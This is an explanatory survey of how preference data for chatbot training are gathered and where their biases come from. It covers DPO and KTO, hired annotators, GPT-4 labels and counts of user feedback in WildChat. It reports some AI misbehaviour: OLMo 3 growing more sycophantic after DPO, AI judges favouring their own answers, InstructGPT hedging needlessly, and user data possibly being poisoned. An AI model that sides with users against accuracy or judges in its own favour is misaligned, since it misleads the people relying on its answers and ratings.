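# Learning preferences from real user conversations, and whether it reduces the bias of alignment data

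## What is preference data, and what does it mean to call it biased?

Preference data record which answers people, or AI models standing in for them, prefer. Companies that build chatbots use these data late in training, when a language model can write fluent text but is not yet a good assistant. Most of the data come from hired annotators or other AI models. Live conversations are another source, because users complain, rephrase their requests, correct the chatbot and thank it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *WildFeedback* that preferences drawn from such conversations avoid much of the subjectivity and bias of the usual sources. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how the training works and some care with the word "bias", which covers several different faults.

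### From pretraining to preferences

During pretraining, a language model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't specifically train it to be useful. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

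So developers train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it prompts with good answers, and it learns to imitate those answers. They then train it on preferences. *WildTrace* (2026) still lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning as the standard stages, and the openly documented models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through all three in that order.

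The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual reason for using pairs, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert also notes that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other answer shown, so both may be right or both wrong.

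The older way of using the pairs starts by training a reward model to score answers as people would. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B). Here r is an answer's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives one half when the scores are equal. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version, called the reference model.

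Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal, high reward minus a penalty for straying, and note that its ideal solution has a known formula. Turned around, the formula expresses an answer's reward through the language model's own probabilities, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains, for one pair, is the loss

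$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the dispreferred one, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The number β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its reference.

With β = 0.1, the two models are identical at the start, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or 0.693. Now suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 (making it about 2.7 times as likely) and lowered that of the other by 1. The expression in the brackets becomes 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.2), about 0.598. If the judge had labelled the pair the other way round, the same change would have raised the loss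 to 0.798, and training would have tended to reverse it. The formula doesn't include the judge's reasons, so a careless or prejudiced label affects the model as much as a considered one.

DPO needs preference pairs, which people rarely produce in ordinary life. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that learns from single answers, each marked only as desirable or undesirable. The method measures how much more or less likely an answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model, and compares this with a baseline for the model's general drift. It then pushes desirable answers above the baseline and undesirable ones below it. The push weakens when an answer is far from the baseline in either direction.

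KTO can work even when the desirable and undesirable labels are very unbalanced. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples before training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO. This helps with feedback from users, who have no reason to praise and criticize equally often.

### Where the preferences come from

An annotator is a person recruited to judge answers to prompts that someone else usually wrote. MultiPref, one of the few public collections that identify the annotator behind each judgement, used 227 annotators and had four judge each comparison. Lambert says that a smaller contract with a data vendor for this kind of work costs around $500,000, with deliveries typically spread over six weeks, and that many newer teams skip human data altogether.

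Instead, they often use AI labels, which are preference judgements made by a language model. In UltraFeedback, a widely used example, GPT-4 rates several answers to each prompt. Its makers then paired the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Companies now also generate training data from written specifications or "constitutions" for their models, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of real Claude conversations, says that human feedback still plays a central role.

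User feedback is any sign, during ordinary use, that a user found an answer good or bad. Users give explicit feedback on request, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button or choosing between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side. Implicit feedback is what others have to infer from what the user writes or does next. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a chart and then writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" This is a new request, but it also shows that the first chart fell short.

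The line between explicit and implicit feedback is a little blurry in the literature. Shi and colleagues say that users "explicitly" express satisfaction when they write "thank you" or dissatisfaction when they write "revise it". But users make these remarks unprompted, and a classifier has to find them among everything else they type, so they belong with implicit feedback.

A complaint about one answer gives a developer only half of a preference pair, because it identifies a bad answer but doesn't supply a better one. The developer can either use a training method that works from ratings of single answers, such as KTO, or add the missing answer. In practice, another language model usually writes that answer, so data described as user feedback can contain a good deal of AI judgement.

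### Two public logs

The companies with the most conversations seldom publish them, so most open research on feedback in conversation uses two logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

WildChat's makers put a free version of ChatGPT on a public web page and collected anonymous transcripts from users who agreed to it. The first full release held one million conversations, with over 2.5 million exchanges. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and includes newer OpenAI models. Despite its name, the public version contains 3.20 million conversations, because the makers removed 1.54 million as toxic, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). About 1.02 million remained after the removal of duplicates, overlap with the earlier release, and conversations not in English. A filter for repeated wording cut those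 to 247,830, since much of the log repeats the same few requests. Users talked to one model at a time and, as *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes, gave no ratings, so any judgment of an answer has to come from the text.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is older and covers a wider range of models. It contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 IP addresses. The website used to collect them was free and required no registration, and users consented by accepting its terms of use. Nearly half of the conversations are with the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, the site's default model. The average conversation has two turns, which leaves little room for users to react to the model's responses.

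Liu and colleagues describe this log as coming from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote. They contrast it with WildChat, which they think is closer to real needs. Their description of the log is roughly right, but the site also let people chat with one model or pick two to compare, and the log mixes all three kinds of conversation. The published version leaves out the votes, so researchers must infer what users thought from their next message, as they must with WildChat.

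WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M capture different slices of chatbot use, and they differ in more than subject matter. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to identify the source of a conversation from the user's messages, with the model's replies masked and any telltale markers deleted. It distinguished WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M 78.7% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When Suh and Chang matched the two samples on topic, purpose, type of follow-up and length, accuracy fell only to 74.9%. A finding from one log may therefore not hold in the other, let alone in the private logs of a company with hundreds of millions of users.

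### Four things "bias" can mean

Shi and colleagues say that learning from users addresses several problems with the usual data: human labels are subjective, annotators differ from real users, and AI labels can set off feedback loops. People call all of these problems "bias", but the faults are different. Judgements may vary with the judge, the data may consistently reward the wrong thing, the people or topics in the data may be unrepresentative, and errors may grow as one model's output is used to train the next. A source of preferences can have one of these faults without the others, so the claim for user feedback needs a separate test for each.

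**Judgements that vary with the judge.** *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. Neither is mistaken, which becomes a problem when training reduces their choices to a single score, as the Bradley-Terry model does. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when judges contradict each other, the ideal DPO model can even favour the minority's answer, if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. (With a 60–40 split and β = 0.1, the reference model would have to make that answer about 58 times as likely as the other, so this is an extreme case.) When users judge replies to their own questions, it is at least clear whose taste should count for each question, but the trained model will also answer other people.

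Preference data can be called biased when there is a systematic error in what they reward. Disagreements among judges partly cancel out in a large sample, but a leaning they all share does not. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) showed this with artificial annotators that favoured answers signed with certain names. A model that at first used each kind of signature equally often gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96 after DPO.

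Suppose each annotator adds a private bonus to any answer with some feature, such as Markdown formatting. Ferrara and colleagues show mathematically that we can learn from the votes how these bonuses differ between annotators, but not their average. The votes would be the same whether everybody overrated formatting by one point or formatting was really worth one point more. Somebody has to decide whether a shared liking is an error or a legitimate taste, and Ferrara and colleagues call that decision normative.

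Much of the literature on AI labels adopts a standard for bias without discussing the choice. For example, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any departure of the AI's preferences from those of humans, so human judges have no bias by definition. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) has a broader notion, measurement bias, which covers problems that arise because a label is only a proxy for what matters, as when "arrested" stands in for "committed a crime". A thumbs-up or a thank-you is also a proxy in this sense.

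Preference data can be biased even when no judge has compared the answers. The preference data for OLMo 3 includes 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller model wrote every dispreferred one, on the assumption that the larger model does better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 became more than twice as prone to sycophantic agreement, siding with the user at the expense of accuracy, during its DPO stage. Training only on the pairs from the large and small models made it more sycophantic than training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

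**Preference data can come from an unrepresentative set of people or topics**, even if each judgement is sound. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* calls this representation bias and traces it to how the population is chosen and sampled. Annotator data depends on whom the company hired, while user data depends on who chose to use the product. The Allen Institute for AI says its WildChat dataset drew mostly developers and people connected to IT. Only some users then react to an answer in writing, which adds selection bias, a distortion that arises because the cases that enter a dataset differ from those that don't. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warned in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that cost would push companies to take free data from the users of their products, and that such data could be biased or even deliberately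 poisoned.

**Errors that grow through a feedback loop.** In a feedback loop, a model's outputs shape the data used to train it or its successor. Shi and colleagues worry that when models judge models, each generation reflects the quirks of the last a little more strongly. Some looping is deliberate. Lambert explains that preference data work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related model, and developers commonly repeat the cycle of collecting and training several times. Whether the judge is a person or a model, an error in one round will shape the answers available in the next. Live users add another route, because the model's answers also influence what they later ask for and expect.

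## What biases come with labels from hired annotators and from AI models?

Shi and colleagues' complaints about annotators and AI labels are not equally well supported. Good evidence supports much of the complaint about annotators, though some of the problem comes from how developers combine annotators' judgements. The complaint about AI labels rests on biases that researchers have measured well in individual AI judges, and on a feedback loop that has mostly been inferred.

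### Forty contractors

The usual historical example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a survey of the team, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

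To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Where it measured agreement, the contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about as often as researchers had in an earlier project on summaries.

InstructGPT was trained on the judgments of 40 contractors, so it might simply have learned their individual tastes. To check, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The reward models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. New contractors, who had produced no training data, also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. So individual quirks mattered little, but the new contractors came from the same vendors, and neither test could detect a taste that all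 such workers share.

Some biases in hired annotators' labels come from the employer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this hedging by telling the contractors to reward humility about what one knows. They acknowledge that the model learned the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'.

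### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines individual annotators' votes in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Annotators picked opposite winners in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs that every annotator judged a tie or only slightly different. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

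They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, and unclear prompts in 20% and 22%. Outright errors in an answer, which some annotators may have missed or forgiven, came up in 14% and 24%. These shares are rough because the samples were small and the three sorters agreed only moderately. Still, most of the disagreement seems to come from taste and interpretation, which more careful annotation wouldn't remove.

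Standard training handles disagreement between annotators badly. Developers usually reduce the votes to a majority choice, and the public version of HelpSteer2 left out the most contested examples. Skywork, a leading reward model, gave its favoured answer an average 84% chance of winning on pairs where annotators agreed, and still gave one answer a 76% chance on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more broadly that how developers combine valid disagreements decides which interpretations a model can learn. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every vote to predict a spread of scores, and these models were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. Replacing annotators with users wouldn't by itself preserve information about disagreement, because that information is lost during standard training.

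### Whose opinions the models reflect

A small group of similar judges might also pass on its opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested this with OpinionQA, which has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the American public. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The score is 1 when the two distributions match, and it falls the further probability has to move along the scale of options to turn one into the other. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options, a model that always picks the second scores 2/3, and a model that always picks the fourth scores 0.

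Models trained only on internet text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were relatively closer to liberal, educated and wealthier people, but their match with every group was worse. Between davinci, which had no such training, and text-davinci-003, which did, the score fell from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative people and from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals. The match probably got worse because text-davinci-003 usually put over 99% of its probability on one option, while real groups are divided.

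The groups whose views the models matched more closely after feedback training resemble InstructGPT's contractors. OpenAI's team had no one over 65, and people in that age group matched poorly with every model. Santurkar and colleagues are cautious about linking the shift to the contractors because OpenAI hasn't published who labelled the data for its commercial models. A feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs showed no such shift.

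Later work suggests that the link between annotators and a model's opinions is less simple. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) scored the survey options directly with seven open reward models. The models were similar in which demographic groups they matched more or less closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and the closest match was with less educated people from the American South. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in OpenAI's chat models. Which groups a model matches best seems to depend on the kind of model and how one measures the match. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews this literature and finds firmer support for two other patterns. Models' answers lean towards Western values, and they vary less than people's do, especially after instruction tuning.

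### Judging a stranger's prompt

The person who asks a question knows why they asked, how much they already understand and, often, whether the answer worked when they tried it, while an annotator has only the text. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts from its customers. They had to infer what the customer wanted without seeing where the customer would use the answer, and could skip a prompt if the intention was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues say the contractors' reading might differ from what the customer intended.

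One HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server's virtues in the first person, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. Annotators can reasonably disagree about which is better, but the person who wrote the prompt almost certainly knows which one they meant, so their feedback is better evidence than an annotator's in cases like this. It helps less with disagreements about length or style.

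*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) lies between the two approaches. The researchers paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, write their own prompts and rate up to four opening answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". However, the researchers steered two thirds of the conversations towards personal values or controversial topics.

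Preferences still differed among 14 people who asked versions of "Does God exist?", half of them religious. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. No model was the favourite of a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of coming first when people compared it with three others.

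Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the population's average rating tended to be a little higher than when a representative group of 100 Americans chose, but non-white people were worse off. A company can check for this kind of loss only if it knows who gave each rating. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment in tailoring models to individuals, still relied on the 2024 dataset because few others have the features it needed.

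### How GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback

To build UltraFeedback, which later served as a baseline for *WildFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, so some prompts came from real users even though the judgements didn't. For each instruction, the researchers picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer.

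GPT-4 scored the four answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for each and giving its reasons. Cui and colleagues showed it all four answers at once so that it would apply the same standards to each. They also chose models of different sizes within the same family, so that each family's style would appear in both good and bad answers. But GPT-4 was one of the 17 models that wrote answers, so it sometimes scored its own.

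As a check, three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with a given student 59.7% of the time on average, about as often as the students agreed with each other (54.7% to 58.1%, depending on the pair). It matched the students' majority view in 68.6% of cases.

The same model, GPT-4, also judged the benchmarks on which Cui and colleagues compared their trained chatbot with others. On 266 pairs where at least two students agreed, the students gave the chatbot an average win rate of 64.3%, close to GPT-4's 67.3%. The gaps were larger on some sets of questions, with GPT-4 giving it 61.0% on one set where the students gave it 46.3%, and 57.1% on another where the students gave it 68.1%.

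How well AI labels match human labels also depends on who the human annotators are. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that, on 209 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with highly educated, specially trained annotators 64% of the time and with annotators from the general public 44% of the time.

### What AI judges favour

An LLM judge may favour an answer because it is long, because of where it appears in the comparison, or because the judge itself wrote it. These biases vary a lot between judges, and some older results do not hold for every newer model.

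Length is the best-known case. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When tested on answers that were padded or cut short, Claude and GPT-4o penalized the filler but still rewarded completeness, as a good judge should. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested, and below 0.005 in 17 of them. But it used only one set of instructions and one measure of length, and it warns against assuming that the bias is gone elsewhere. In judges that also read images, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length bias was a bigger problem than position bias.

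*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a result that may help explain why length bias persists. When AI judges rated how wordy models were, their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual length of the answers, compared with 0.44 for human raters. This doesn't mean the judges liked long answers, but they relied on length much more than people did.

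Position bias is easier to deal with, because a developer can ask the judge twice with the order of the answers reversed, or randomize the order. *Reliability without Validity* reports an average position bias of 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The judges differed far more in how well they handled hard comparisons. On the JudgeBench test, the Anthropic models had an average kappa of 0.770, while three OpenAI models averaged 0.467.

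Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026). It is harder to measure, since a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) cites research in which models rated their own texts higher even when human annotators found the quality equal. *Judging the Judges* found that the effect differed between models and didn't always follow model family. Using another company's model as the judge may not be enough to avoid the bias, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes evidence that judges favour models that behave like them.

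*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that rich formatting and fake references sway human judges as well as AI ones. Unlike a human annotator, a single AI judge can label a whole dataset. Using a panel of several models reduces the biases peculiar to each but not the ones they share. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often failed to credit answers that another model had rewritten to address a user's complaints.

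### How a leaning could feed on itself

A single round of DPO training can turn an AI judge's mild preference into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model can answer a prompt equally well with a list or in prose, and at first does each half the time. An AI judge picks the list in 60% of the pairs that contain one of each. In the Bradley-Terry model, this gives a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The ideal DPO model multiplies the original odds of a list by e^(difference/β). With β = 0.1 the factor is about 58, so the ideal model would write lists about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal, and a larger β shrinks the effect, so that with β = 1 the share would be 60%.

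For the next round, the developers sample pairs of answers from the new model. Only about 3% of the pairs now contain one list and one prose answer, down from half at the start, so very few labels can correct the model's habit of writing lists. If the developers then use this model as the judge, or train a judge on its answers, the judge may favour lists more strongly than the original judge did, because judges tend to rate text similar to their own more highly. Its labels would then push the next model further towards lists.

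A human judge who liked lists as much would have the same effect in the first round, but only with AI labels can the trained model become the next judge.

Researchers have observed several parts of this process separately. They have measured the biases of judges, and Ferrara and colleagues showed that DPO passed a bias from artificial annotators to the model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* notes that reward models also favour longer answers.

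There is also evidence that models' answers have become too alike to reveal what people want. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers expressing different values, such as religious and secular replies to someone struggling with a loss. They then had 21 models answer the same prompts. The range of values in the models' English answers covered only 41% of the people's preference scores. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, the set often had no traditional answer to choose. Standard training methods failed to learn the missing preferences even from PRISM. The models could express other values, however, and asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised the average share of sets containing a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. These results don't show that AI labels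 caused the similarity, since the models also share much of their pretraining data and their makers have many of the same goals.

The last step, in which a judge trained on AI labels passes on a stronger bias than it received, is largely inferred. Shi and colleagues assert it and cite others, but don't measure it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that biases compound across generations of models, citing studies in which newer models show stronger social biases than older ones, and hiring experiments in which people copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased AI system. But newer models are also larger and trained on different data, so comparing them with older models can't isolate the effect of AI labels. And if length bias is close to zero in many recent judges, at least one known bias hasn't grown across generations.

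### The case for hired and AI judges

Annotators follow written rules, which a developer can inspect and change. For its final evaluations, OpenAI told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases, and explained when to make exceptions. It also screened applicants for their ability to recognize harmful content. If the instruction to reward humility caused InstructGPT's hedging, OpenAI could rewrite the instruction. A user complaining about a chatbot follows no such rules, and may be objecting because it refused a dangerous request.

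Developers can also choose their annotators, while they have much less control over who uses their chatbots. Kirk and colleagues recruited samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang, Milli and colleagues later published 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries, balanced on the same traits. So the narrowness of InstructGPT's annotator team reflects decisions about hiring and money that another developer can make differently.

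Annotators also know they are supplying data and are paid for it. PRISM's participants gave informed consent and earned £9 an hour, and 17 of the 19 OpenAI contractors who answered a survey thought their pay was fair. Annotators can bring expertise, or decline a prompt they don't understand.

AI labels are cheap and plentiful, with over a million pieces of feedback in UltraFeedback alone, and reward models trained on them can predict human choices well. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback without any human preference labels. Across four datasets of human preferences, it predicted the human choice 66.8% of the time on average, against 60.1% for the best earlier open model with results on all four. This is good evidence that GPT-4's labels captured much of what annotators like. But the test counts the annotators' choices as correct, so a reward model can score well by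 sharing their mistakes.

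## How often do users give feedback in conversation, and how well can it be detected?

To learn from users' reactions, developers need a definition of feedback and a detector, which is usually another language model with written instructions. Researchers have used different definitions and detectors, sometimes on the same conversations. Their estimates range from feedback in about one conversation in eight to feedback in more than half of all later messages.

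### Two ways to classify a reaction

Shi and colleagues built WildFeedback with an adapted version of SPUR, a method that Lin, Neville and colleagues published in 2024. SPUR repeatedly prompts GPT-4 to generalise from conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which produces a list of patterns, or rubrics, that mark satisfied and dissatisfied users. A model can then look for the same patterns in conversations without ratings.

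Shi and colleagues adopted nine satisfaction rubrics and nine dissatisfaction rubrics with minor changes. They gave the definitions to GPT-4o, which labelled each user message with every signal that applied, or with none. The table lists all eighteen, with invented example messages.

| Satisfaction signal | Example | Dissatisfaction signal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "Thanks, that helps" | Negative feedback | "This is useless" |
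| Learning | "I never knew that, how interesting" | Revision | "Rewrite the second paragraph" |
| Compliance | "I restarted the router as you suggested" | Factual error | "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney" |
| Praise | "Excellent poem!" | Unrealistic expectation | "I don't care that you can't make calls, phone them" |
| Personal details | "I'm training for my first marathon, actually" | No engagement | "Write a poem", just after the chatbot asked a question |
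| Humour | "You should do stand-up" | Ignored | "That's not what I asked" |
| Acknowledgement | "OK, I see why that works" | Lower quality | "The other chatbot did this better" |
| Positive closure | "That's all I needed, bye!" | Insufficient detail | "Which settings exactly?" |
| Getting there | "Closer, but still too formal" | Style | "Use bullet points, not paragraphs" |

Some of these don't clearly show whether the user liked the answer. People may share personal details because they liked the last reply, or because it didn't fit their situation. "Getting there" is both praise and complaint, and the instructions require GPT-4o to check for dissatisfaction as well when it applies that label.

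When expert annotators applied the rubrics, requests for revision made up 50% of the dissatisfaction signals, factual errors 19%, and style only 7%. Praise and gratitude together made up half of the satisfaction signals.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) proposed the other main scheme in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. They wanted a small set of classes that a reader could recognise from the text without guessing at the user's mood. They adapted four negative classes from earlier research on dialogue errors and added one for praise. The counts in the table come from 223 conversations that one of them read by hand.

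| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Points out an error and says how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praises or thanks the chatbot | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The examples for rephrasing and for correcting differ by one word, so it's no surprise that readers sometimes disagree about which is which. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out users who notice an error and carry on, because this can't be detected from their messages. They also treat requests for clarification as only mildly negative, since the user seems to think the answer was heading in the right direction.

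### Why the counts disagree

Several teams have counted reactions in WildChat, a log of conversations with a free version of ChatGPT. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025), a study from Meta, used GPT-4o to sort follow-up messages into new requests, renewed attempts at the same task with feedback, renewed attempts without feedback, and praise. One user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay replied "i said 2000 + word", which counts as a renewed attempt with feedback. Another, who had already received 20 additional summer-camp themes, asked for "20 more", which counts as a renewed attempt without feedback.

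*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b to label 10,000 follow-up messages as negative, neutral or positive. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, using Don-Yehiya and colleagues' classes.

| Count | What it covers | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn | 12.8% at most |
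| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by hand | 223 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations with more than one turn | 35% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by model | 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one turn | 48.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 WildChat follow-up messages | 17% negative, 1% positive |
| Jin and colleagues | WildChat user messages, including first requests | 26.5% renewed attempts with feedback, 1.25% praise |
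| Liu and colleagues | 179 follow-up messages from 34 WildChat conversations | 92% |

The 12.8% needs a small correction. Shi and colleagues found satisfaction signals in 5,447 conversations and dissatisfaction signals in 13,582. They seem to have added these counts and divided by the total number of conversations, which counts a conversation twice if it contains both signals. The true share of conversations that GPT-4o flagged is between 9.1%, if every conversation with a satisfaction signal also had a dissatisfaction signal, and 12.8%, if none did. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of why users give so little feedback, attributes a much lower figure of 3.89% to WildFeedback. It divides by about a million conversations, most of which ended after one answer, so the user had no chance to react. But its count of conversations with feedback, 38,992, is about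 twice what Shi and colleagues' own table supports.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether feedback is measured per conversation or per message. A long conversation gives the user many chances to react, so the share of conversations with feedback is higher than the share of messages. Per message, Shi and colleagues' figures fall to 1.3% for satisfaction and 4.4% for dissatisfaction. Jin and colleagues' total includes first requests, which can't contain feedback on an answer. Excluding them raises the share of messages that are renewed attempts with feedback from 26.5% to 36%.

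That widens the gap with Peng and colleagues, who found negative feedback in only 17% of follow-ups from the same log. The definitions differ, though, because Jin and colleagues' class includes any "revised prompt". They also showed GPT-4o only the user's first request and the current one, without the chatbot's answers, so a user still working on the original task in the sixth message can look like someone trying again. This probably helps explain why the class covers 83% of user messages after the fifth turn.

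One of their examples shows that the same message could be evidence for an answer, against it, or neither, depending on the definition used. A user asks what wearing a hood signifies in an imaginary world, gets an answer, and then asks how the different social classes in that world see it. Jin and colleagues class this second question as a renewed attempt with feedback, and they use messages of that class to revise answers they treat as unsatisfactory. Peng and colleagues would probably have classed it as neutral in their first count, because it follows from the answer. For their training data, they added a "positive engagement" class, which treats such interest as a mild sign of approval.

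The share of conversations flagged as containing feedback seems to depend more on the detector than on the corpus. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the same detector on the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and in WildChat, and it flagged 454 and 485 of them, respectively. But on WildChat, their detector flagged nearly four times as large a share of conversations as Shi and colleagues' did.

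Liu and colleagues' counts are the hardest to generalise from. They found feedback in more than half of later user messages, including 165 of 179 in WildChat. But the WildChat messages come from just 34 conversations, and nearly half were a user's fifth message or later, so a few long conversations weigh heavily. The other 75 conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so they can't be used to estimate how common feedback is in the whole log. They are still useful for seeing when users react, with feedback in 43 of 74 second messages and 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards.

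Complaints outnumber praise in every count that separates the two, but the ratio varies widely. Shi and colleagues' data has only 3.4 dissatisfied messages for each satisfied one, because their satisfaction rubrics also include jokes, personal details and plain acknowledgements. When only actual praise is counted, the ratio is about 10 to 1 in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' hand count, 17 to 1 for Peng and colleagues, and 21 to 1 for Jin and colleagues.

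Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that feedback becomes more common as chatbots improve. They compare LMSYS-Chat-1M with a set of conversations from 2019, in which other researchers had found only 11 pieces of feedback in 100 conversations. That is less than half the rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M, even though the older chatbot made plenty of mistakes for users to complain about. But this is one small comparison between different systems with different users, and LMSYS-Chat-1M ends in August 2023. Jin and colleagues expect their own percentages to change considerably as models improve and users learn that models may train on what they write.

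### How well people and models recognise feedback

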